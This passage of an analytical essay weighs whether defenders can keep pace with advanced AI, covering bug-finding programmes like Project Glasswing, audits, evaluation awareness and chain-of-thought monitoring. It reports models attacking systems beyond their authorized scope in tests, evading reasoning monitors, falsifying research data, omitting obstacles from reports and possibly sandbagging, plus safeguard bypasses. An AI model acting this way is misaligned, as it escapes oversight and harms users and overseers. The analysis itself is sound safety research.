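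The process sustains itself only if AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of capability takes 50% more work than the one before. If each doubling also makes research 60% faster, the next one takes about 94% as long as the last, and progress accelerates without any extra people. If it makes research only 30% faster, the next doubling takes 15% longer and progress slows down. Nobody knows the real values. They depend partly on how much research has to wait for experiments on scarce computers, since better ideas can only partly make up for the shortage.

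OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates from internal figures that, between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks the company's agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and a quarter of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

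This unevenness limits the overall gain. If agents did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast. OpenAI's survey of its researchers also suggests a modest gain. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If output were proportional to headcount, the agents would make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a rough guess based on opinions, but it is far below a tenfold gain.

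OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research. Its agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so the loop was not yet running without people. However, the median researcher's daily use of the agents, at list prices, rose 62% between September and October to $2,400. Higher spending doesn't prove faster progress, and OpenAI sells these agents, so it has some interest in reporting that its own staff value them. But success rates at least doubled in seven months, so there is little reason to be confident that the loop will stay this weak for long.

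Even an intelligence explosion might not give the leader an unbeatable advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a state could protect its nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts they cite expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it has much effect. Theft would help a rival state catch up but would do little for defenders such as hospitals, and the stolen model might be the misaligned one.

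### Buterin's second-strongest AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made the most detailed case that defenders can be somewhat behind and still protect themselves. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its bad ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings.

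Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a better immune response by one and a half. Multiplied together, these make 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles. But a tenfold cut might not, because epidemiologists often say that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. That would leave more than one new infection per case, and the disease would keep spreading. Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure works equally well alongside the others, and an attacker could design a disease to get around the defences. Buterin thinks a high chance of an attack partly failing would be enough to deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose.

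Whether the second-strongest AI would be in time depends on four quantities. Let D be the date at which the leading AI could first have planned such a defence and A the date at which it can first carry out the attack. An AI that trails by L can plan the defence at D + L, and it needs a further time F to get the equipment installed. The defence is ready only if D + L + F comes before A, so the largest lag that defenders can afford is

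L = (A − D) − F.

If two years pass between D and A, and installation takes 18 months, the defenders' models can lag by up to six months. That is enough time for a close commercial rival, but not for an open-weight model nine months behind.

A research feedback loop makes this much harder. If progress is twice as fast, the two years between D and A shrink to one. If installation still takes 18 months, even a defender with no lag is six months late. Buterin would answer that installation will get faster too, because the same technology that builds the attacker's factories can build filters. This is reasonable if the second-strongest AI has factories, money and permission to enter people's buildings. In *AI 2027* the leading AI already controls a vast robot economy, so the defenders would need comparable resources as well as comparable intelligence.

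Buterin names three other conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack everyone else's defences at once, and it must not control public opinion so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He accepts that if only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, it will find many bugs in the short term. In the long run he expects software developers to have similar tools and to remove the bugs from critical programs before release. A lead is therefore most dangerous before developers can do this, when one undiscovered flaw in a widely used program might be enough for an attack to succeed.

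Some defences depend much less on matching the attacker's intelligence. An air filter catches particles regardless of who designed them. A correct proof that a program cannot leak its password holds against any opponent, who must then attack the hardware, the people or the assumptions behind the proof. Defending against persuasion depends more on intelligence, because the defender's AI has to judge each new message as it arrives. Buterin wants everyone to have a loyal AI only slightly less intelligent than the persuader, but he does not estimate how much less intelligent it could be and still protect its user.

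He concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets so far ahead that nobody else even roughly keeps up. People might not notice that this had happened. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and that tests of its ability are imprecise, so two rivals may each believe they are ahead.

Buterin proposes slowing the leaders, for example through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and spreading the technology so that others can keep up. But spreading it also makes it available to attackers. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for a competitor of the model's developer, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of earlier open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues add that the abilities that help attackers can also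 help people secure their own systems.

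## Getting capable models and their fixes to the systems at risk

A defensive model as capable as the attacker's protects no one until its work reaches the machines at risk. For software, the fielding delay includes the time needed to get the model to people who can use it, find the flaws, repair them, and install the repairs on every machine that runs the software. AI has shortened some of these steps far more than others.

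### From a flaw to an installed repair

Billions of devices run wolfSSL, a free library that other programs use to encrypt data and check identities. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognize genuine websites. In a May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of a fake bank site that would look perfectly legitimate to customers.

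AI has sped up the discovery of bugs more than any other step. Several organizations told Anthropic that the model let them find bugs more than ten times as fast. Anthropic's April launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

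Somebody then has to confirm that the flaw is real, not already fixed, and as serious as the model rated it. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating. False alarms waste the time of the volunteers who maintain much of this software and already receive a flood of poor AI-written reports. Anthropic's free OSS Scanner sends its findings straight to maintainers without human review. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports.

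People who find a flaw in someone else's program usually report it privately and set a deadline for making it public. The usual deadline has been 90 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) explains that Anthropic will allow only 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same ones. If an attacker has a 5% chance each month of finding a given flaw, the chance of finding it during three months of secrecy is 14%. At 30% a month, it is 66%, and users may be safer if they know about the danger and can disconnect the program. But a deadline does not ensure that a flaw gets patched. In November 2026, Anthropic was still holding serious reports that were past the old 90-day limit.

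Writing a patch for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found takes two weeks on average. Models can draft the code, but a person normally has to check that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. SecurityWeek notes that even in Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning a company's own code, a human must approve each fix before deployment. Some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they cannot keep up.

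The last step is installing the fix: a repaired copy of wolfSSL protects a router only after the manufacturer builds it into an update and the owner installs that update. In November 2026, Oracle and the OpenJDK project released a fix for a Java flaw that let attackers run their own code on several widely used business applications. As The Hacker News' *Java4Shell Flaw (CVE-2026-114938) Enables Pre-Auth RCE in Jira, Jenkins, Keycloak and More* (2026) points out, many vendors build their own versions of Java from OpenJDK's code, so their customers had to wait for those vendors too. While customers wait, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. Anthropic expects repairs to take especially long in critical infrastructure and where the only fix is to change an internet standard.

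Finding flaws faster shortens only one stage of the process. If finding a flaw takes one month and everything afterwards takes three, instant discovery saves a quarter of the time. Faster discovery can also create a queue. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can repair 10 flaws a week, and a model sends them 50 a week for ten weeks. At the end, 400 flaws are still waiting, and the last will wait another 40 weeks. Maintainers can repair the worst flaws first, but only after someone has identified them.

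### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can give defenders a head start by letting vetted organizations use a model before its general release. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The choice of partners makes sense because one repair to a widely used program can protect millions of people.

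The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank chiefs, and that financial institutions pushed for access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on that organization alone could affect over 100 million people.

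According to Anti-Abuse, OpenAI has a similar program, Daybreak, which gives defenders access to GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work. HaystackID dates that model's release to 7 May 2026, a month after Glasswing began. Defenders therefore had more than one possible supplier in case one company withdrew its model or could not vet applicants quickly.

Anthropic has since widened access in two ways. From August, customers of Claude Security could have the newer Claude Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the findings, but could not give the model other instructions. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate program for security professionals and created three tiers of access. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, lists regional hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers among those who can apply for the broadest tier, Defense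 Access. Organizations can apply for the second tier, which lets them simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test. The third is for a few organizations, vetted with the US government's help, that test power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure.

The restrictions also limit defenders. In a test of multi-stage attacks, the safeguards under Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts, while those in the second tier blocked none. An independent maintainer, who can apply only for Defense Access, will therefore find it hard to rehearse a full attack on their own software. Looser rules would help that maintainer but would also help any criminal who got through the vetting.

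Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members in June were at most about one in a thousand of that number. The rest still benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a program they use, but they miss out on help with their own code and settings, such as a hospital's home-made booking system or a password that nobody changed. Even members can lose access. Anthropic reports that the US government once issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5.

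### How many flaws people have fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that more than 33,000 of them have so far been rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, based on data from 33 organizations. That is about 7% of the flaws, but the true share is probably higher, because fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many they had patched.

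Open-source software appears to be faring worse. VulnCheck, which sells advice on which flaws to fix first, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records on 2 November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. That was 15 more fixes than on 8 September. VulnCheck considers this a staggering failure.

The comparison exaggerates the problem. The figure of 37,966 probably counts "candidates", which Anthropic's dashboard (2026) defines as every crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced, before anyone has checked it. Maintainers can't patch a flaw until someone has confirmed and reported it. The number of fixes may also be too low. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the records list as fixed, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

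A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. For flaws of every severity, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%. These numbers date from only six weeks after the launch, so many maintainers had not had long to respond.

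Companies that repaired their own code did much better. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, they used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to these companies not having to go through outside volunteers. At this stage, the delay in fielding fixes seems to depend less on the model's ability than on whether the people who find a flaw also control the code.

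Attackers have made little use of the unrepaired flaws so far. VulnCheck knows of attacks using two of the 442 it traced to Anthropic. Todd cites VulnCheck's wider finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for flaws in general. These low rates are reassuring about ordinary criminals, who need only a few reliable ways in and choose the profitable ones. They are much less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might be able to use flaws that no criminal has the time or skill to exploit, and would not have to care about profit.

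### The adaptation period

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears at a leading company and when it spreads to almost everyone. Since the spread is hard to stop, society should use this time to prepare. Defender-first access is one way to do this.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks after only about five months. Partners had patched thousands of flaws by then, but most of the open-source findings still had to be confirmed or fixed.

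An adaptation period helps against people who get the capability late, but if the attacker is the newest model, it has the capability from the first day. The company might gain some time by containing the model after training and using it to look for flaws. This works only if the containment holds and the model doesn't withhold flaws for its own use, the danger Karnofsky described.

Work by older models would still help, because each flaw they fix leaves one fewer for a newer model to exploit. How much it helps depends on how many flaws they miss. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox 148, then used Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 and found and fixed 271, more than ten times as many. Some of these may have been in new code, but the result suggests that one generation of models can miss many flaws that the next can find. The gap between older models and a superintelligence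 could be much wider.

### Defenses that factories have to make

A software patch can be copied for almost nothing, but air filters, vaccines and protective masks have to be manufactured one at a time, so production limits how quickly they can be deployed. If factories can equip 2% of a country's buildings with better filters each month, equipping all of them takes about four years. An AI that designs a better filter in an afternoon does not shorten that time unless it also helps build more factories, as Buterin expects it will.

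Vaccines have to pass trials as well. Moderna finalized the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. American regulators authorized it in December, after large trials, and producing enough doses for the world took many more months. Better AI could shorten the trials by choosing better candidates, but researchers would still have to follow participants for six months to learn whether a vaccine is still safe after that time.

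Physical defenses have one advantage over software patches because people can put them in place before they know the specific threat. Nobody can patch a flaw until somebody finds it, but people can install filters or stockpile masks years before an attack, without knowing which germ it will use. Most of the delay then comes before the attack, when it does the least harm, instead of after the first cases appear, when the disease can spread in the meantime.

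Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that heavy investment in defensive technology will not make it safe to leave AI development lightly regulated, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Defenses are also harder to produce, since a germ copies itself while its victims need a filter for every building. But that is a reason to start producing them early, and it leaves open how much protection an early start would provide.

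### MIRI's window of exposure

The same institute has argued more generally that defenses could come too late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that it may eventually be possible to protect all critical computer systems. But they expect a period when some AI systems can already carry out attacks and others have not yet finished protecting those systems.

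Anthropic largely agrees about the window. It describes the present as an interim period in which people discover flaws quickly and repair them slowly. At the launch of Glasswing, it said that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months. It argues that defenders can shorten the window and make it less dangerous. Giving them the best model first lets them start before most attackers can. They can also take measures that don't depend on a particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, turning off unneeded features, and keeping detailed logs to detect intruders. An attacker who gets through one flaw then has more work to do and more chances to be caught.

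This answer is good against criminals and a rogue model of roughly today's ability. Defenders need to keep an attack from spreading into a catastrophe, which doesn't require repairing every flaw before the first attack. For example, a hospital that can isolate its network and restore its records from a backup may survive a break-in. The answer is much weaker against a superintelligence, which might steal the second proof of identity or edit the logs, and which could exist before defenders got their head start.

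Scher and colleagues also think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too hard to defend against, much as Scher argued in reply to Barak. They name candidates such as advanced nanotechnology but do not estimate how likely these are, so they are more confident than their evidence supports. The narrower claim about timing does not depend on new technology and fits the record of Glasswing well.

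Each new generation of models may start a new period of exposure. If a stronger model appears every six months and defenders need nine months to find and repair the flaws it can exploit, they will still be working on one generation's flaws when the next model arrives. The exposure will then continue unless defenders cut the delay to less than six months, model development slows down, or the most important programs eventually run out of serious flaws. People could shorten the delay sharply by letting AI approve and install its own repairs, but a model with that permission could also install a flaw.

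## Whether defenders can trust their own AI

Defenders who let an AI install its own repairs need good reason to believe it is aligned. Few companies would knowingly release a misaligned superintelligence, so an attack would more plausibly come from a system whose developer had tested it and missed the misalignment. If the defenders' AI passed the same kind of test, that result is weaker evidence of alignment than it seemed before the attack.

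Suppose people think the usual tests miss either 5% or 50% of misaligned systems, and consider both equally likely. If a system that passed then turns out to be misaligned, the odds that the tests miss 50% rise from even to ten to one, because such a failure is ten times as likely at that rate. An attack by such a system therefore gives defenders less reason to trust their own AI, which passed the same tests, just when they need it most.

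The usual reply is that developers differ in care and methods. If the attacker came from a company that hardly tested its models, its failure is weak evidence about the models of a company that tests thoroughly. This is reasonable, but it needs support. If one developer's tests regularly caught faults that another had missed in its own models, that would suggest their tests miss different faults. OpenAI and Anthropic made a start in summer 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results.

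Defenders also may not be able to count on the more careful developers' models to stay within bounds when others do not. In July 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both publish long safety reports, failed in much the same way. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* describes security tests in which models from both companies attempted real attacks that were not part of the exercise. AISI had to notify the software platform GitHub and the users its agents had dealt with. It urges caution in interpreting the incident, partly because of how it designed the tests.

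Decisions not to release a model are better evidence for the reply. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The decision shows that OpenAI acts on the faults it finds, but it offers no assurance about hidden misalignment, which by definition the company has not found.

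### Four kinds of evidence

Most evidence of alignment comes from behavioral tests. Testers put a model in a situation where it could do something wrong and count how often it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some tests in which the model meets a warning or is denied access. Astra, the company's most capable public model when it was released, looked for a way around these obstacles in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, the rate of harmful side effects such as unauthorized purchases fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. OpenAI built some of these tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned the answers to those.

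Such tests can show that one model behaves better than another in the situations that testers thought of, but they are much worse at ruling out rare failures. If 500 independent runs contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (a rough upper limit at 95% confidence, found by dividing three by the number of runs). At that rate, a defensive AI that makes 10,000 decisions a day would fail about 60 times a day. This limit also assumes that the model's real work resembles the tests, but a system with a hidden aim might misbehave only in a situation that no tester could stage, such as having real control of a power grid.

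An audit for hidden aims looks for the aim itself instead of the bad behavior. Auditors may question the model from many angles, search its training data for anything that could have rewarded an unintended goal, or train it further to see what it reveals. Researchers can measure how good auditors are by having one team train a model to have a secret aim and another team, which does not know the aim, try to find it. The success rate applies to aims planted in today's models. An aim that arose by accident in a superintelligence might be harder to find or to put into words.

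Researchers can also study a model's internals, the numbers that the network computes while producing an answer. If they can identify a pattern that appears when a model states something it represents as false, they can look for that pattern in cases where nobody knows the truth. This could catch a dishonest model whose outward behavior is perfect. However, researchers have to learn the pattern from examples of dishonesty they recognize, and a more capable model may represent things differently. Not finding the pattern is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless they understand most of what the network does.

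The fourth kind of evidence is a model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read them. According to OpenAI, a highly destructive action would usually be detectable without reading the model's reasoning, but deliberate underperformance would not. A model that fails on purpose looks the same as one that cannot solve the problem, unless its reasoning reveals the intent.

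Defenders may not notice if a model leaves out some of the flaws it finds, as Karnofsky feared, because its list can still look complete. Mozilla learned how much Claude Opus 4.6 had missed in Firefox only when it ran a stronger model, but defenders who already use the most capable model have no stronger one to check it with.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, makes behavioral tests much less informative. A misaligned system that wants its developer to release it has good reason to behave well during a test. An aligned system would behave well too, so good behavior no longer helps to distinguish them.

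Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a nearly final version of Astra for three days. At one setting, 41.1% of samples of Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. With the maximum amount of reasoning, Astra's rate was 50.6%. A model can recognize a test without writing this down, so the real rates of recognition may be higher. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence for or against alignment.

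OpenAI tried to get around the problem by making its tests look like ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept the earlier conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step while another AI simulated the computer's responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

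This is better evidence than a staged temptation, because the model apparently did not identify most of the tasks as tests. No flag reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. But these were everyday programming jobs, and a system waiting for a chance to take power would have had little reason to misbehave in them.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. If it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may attack a target that it would leave alone in real life. But a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated is still dangerous if it judges this poorly. OpenAI's card mentions earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then went beyond their instructions.

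### How much a passed audit is worth

The reliability of an audit depends heavily on whether misaligned systems can recognize it. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in ten is misaligned, and that an audit catches 80% of the misaligned systems but wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 20 of the 100 misaligned ones and 855 of the 900 sound ones would pass. Of the 875 systems that passed, 2.3% would be misaligned.

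Suppose misaligned systems behave well during tests, so the audit catches only 20% of them. Then 80 misaligned systems pass along with the same 855 sound ones, and the risk after a pass is 80 out of 935, or 8.6%, compared with 10% without an audit. The table gives the remaining risk after a pass for other starting points.

| Share of systems misaligned | Audit catches 80% | Audit catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
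| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 17.4% | 45.7% |

Nobody knows which row describes superintelligent systems, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is about this. Someone who believes that training usually produces the intended aims can accept a mediocre audit, while someone who expects training to fail half the time should not rely on even the better audit. The catch rate is also uncertain, because researchers can measure it only on existing systems.

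Warnings from a weak audit are also easy to dismiss. In the first example, 125 systems fail the audit and 80 of them, or 64%, are misaligned. In the second, 65 fail and only 20 of them, or 31%, are misaligned. A manager who wants to release a product that failed the second audit could then argue, correctly, that the warning is probably false.

Developers rarely discard a model that fails an audit. They train it further and test it again. This works as intended if the extra training removes the misaligned goal. But if it only changes the model's behavior, each new test is another chance for the model to pass while still misaligned. A misaligned system that the better audit catches 80% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. If developers treat all their systems this way, the chance that a passing system is misaligned rises from 2.3% to about 7%,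 even though the audit is as good as before.

### The evidence in late 2026

AISI tested Astra before its release on difficult hacking exercises in a simulation. Other language models produced the response to everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block harmful hacking. Earlier attempts at the task had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks were outside the scope of the exercise and included deceiving the software's developers.

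OpenAI's card, which came out almost four weeks earlier, reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, in what appears to be an earlier round of the same test. The instructions in those runs did not say whether the internet was in scope. When AISI made clear that it was not, the number fell to 2 of 500. The drop is reassuring for a hospital with a well-written contract, but less so for defenders in an emergency, whose instructions will not cover everything.

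Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. According to Help Net Security, AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the result. Some of the difference between models may also reflect skill, since a weaker model might start such an attack but be unable to finish it.

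OpenAI had announced that Astra never went beyond its authorized target in the company's own test, which also used very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. The tempting target in OpenAI's test was one of two services planted near the task, while in AISI's it was somewhere on a simulated internet. This modest change in the situation was apparently enough to take Astra from no attacks to frequent ones. OpenAI cautions that its result does not show that Astra will respect every boundary.

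These attacks look more like overeagerness than a plan to seize power, since Astra was trying to finish the job it had been given. But they are direct evidence of a danger for defenders, because defense involves just this kind of work. They also show how a model can do well on its developer's tests without having learned the general rule. A superintelligence could make the same mistake with far greater consequences.

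Written reasoning has also become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. Its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and when researchers told it to escape detection, it sometimes succeeded. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of control over its own written reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also do much more without writing down any reasoning. In a passage that Transformer quotes, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

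OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it may be able to escape notice only on simpler tasks. Astra also evaded the monitors mainly when researchers asked it to, so the results are evidence of its ability rather than its aims. But defenders valued written reasoning because it might expose a model that behaved well for the wrong reasons, and they can no longer count on it to do so, whatever Astra's aims are.

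The decline is not a complete surprise. Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the method valuable but "fragile". Astra's architecture lets it repeat parts of its internal computation before it writes anything. OpenAI is quite confident that this did not cause the increase in control, but Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts expect other companies to take the technique further, until nobody can read how a model reaches its decisions.

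Anthropic's risk ratings are less reassuring than they look, because the label has stayed at very low while the risk has grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company had judged Claude Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the company's qualification that the risk is higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had similarly rated Claude Sonnet 5's risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

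Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the older Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the company argues for trust in a model. It starts from prior expectations, such as those based on experience with earlier models and what training rewards. It then adds the results of the alignment assessment, and finally argues that the model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This is a sensible way to combine evidence, since the last step addresses the possibility that the model was only pretending to be aligned. But that step weakens as models become more capable. It would fail completely for a superintelligence, and experience with much weaker models would not be a good substitute.

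OpenAI's next major release continued the trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also on thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. It was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Monitors with access to both its reasoning and its actions could still catch the specific acts of sabotage OpenAI tried. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores on increasingly misleading tests amount to a setback. He also suspects that the model deliberately did badly on some tests of dangerous knowledge, but one outside group found large improvements there, so this is only a guess.

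### Using AI to make AI trustworthy

If people are too slow to solve these problems, AI might help. Carlsmith calls this "AI for AI safety". In his view, the most important form is automated alignment research, in which AI systems propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. AI could also help people forecast dangers, or negotiate and enforce agreements not to build systems that would be too dangerous.

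Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI speeds up AI research. In the safety loop, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next generation safe, and that generation gives them better help with the one after it. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. Carlsmith thinks that if AI does most capability research while alignment research still depends on human labor, people will probably soon have systems they cannot control, unless they manage to slow down a great deal.

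Carlsmith's hopes rest on what he calls a sweet spot, a range of ability in which AI systems can greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. Within this range, people do not have to be certain that an AI is aligned, because it has no way to take over. He suggests slowing development at this stage, since a pause is more useful when capable AI can use the time. He admits that the range may not exist, or that developers may pass through it too quickly for it to matter.

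Carlsmith lists three main objections. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. Misaligned AIs may sabotage safety work in particular, while doing good work on capabilities. And any AI able to help enough may also be able to take over. OpenAI's card gives some direct evidence on sabotage. AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged safety research without prompting, and very few in which it refused to help. But in Apollo's simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, and in none of 20,000 when the instructions explained that false data would harm the models' welfare.

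Sol's result shows that a model already in use can corrupt research when the research topic gives it a reason to. Astra's result suggests that better training can make this about 200 times rarer, but Apollo's doubts about evaluation awareness also apply here. Even a low rate may be too high if the corrupted results concern the tests that decide whether the next model is safe. In answer to some follow-up questions, Astra also repeated its false claims to a human or failed to correct them.

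The deepest disagreement is about whether the plan is circular. Connor Leahy and colleagues, quoted by Carlsmith, say this kind of strategy makes an "ordering error", because people need aligned AI before they can safely use AI to solve alignment. As Carlsmith understood them, MIRI's leaders held that even human researchers are not yet capable enough and that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

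The charge is right about any plan that simply assumes the helpers are trustworthy, but not about all such plans, since people can often use work from someone they do not trust. If an AI suggests a new way to audit models, researchers can try it on models with planted aims and count how many it finds. If it gives a proof, a simple program can check every step. The difficulty is with conclusions that nobody can check in this way, such as a claim that a training method will still produce honest systems at a level of intelligence that does not exist yet. Carlsmith accepts that these problems are serious, but thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI help before people have tried hard to make it work.

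Timing may be the bigger obstacle. Carlsmith worries that AI will learn to do capability research well before it can do safety research, and GPT-6.2 Astra fits this pattern. It was the first model OpenAI released after judging that it met the company's "High" threshold for helping AI to improve itself, and it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that humanity's survival depends on what every developer can handle safely, not just the most careful one. A safety loop that works inside one company would not make the others safer.

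The sweet spot gives defenders a good reason to use AI to repair software and strengthen institutions while the AI is still too weak to take over. It offers much less support for using a superintelligent defender. Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. He expects safety there to require some success in shaping what AIs want, because limits on what they can do will probably not be enough.

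By then, each generation of AI may do much of the work of judging the next. If each has a 3% chance of approving a misaligned successor, and nobody discovers the mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is 26%. Better audits would lower this figure if they improve faster than new systems' ability to pass them.

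## How shared base models make AI systems fail together

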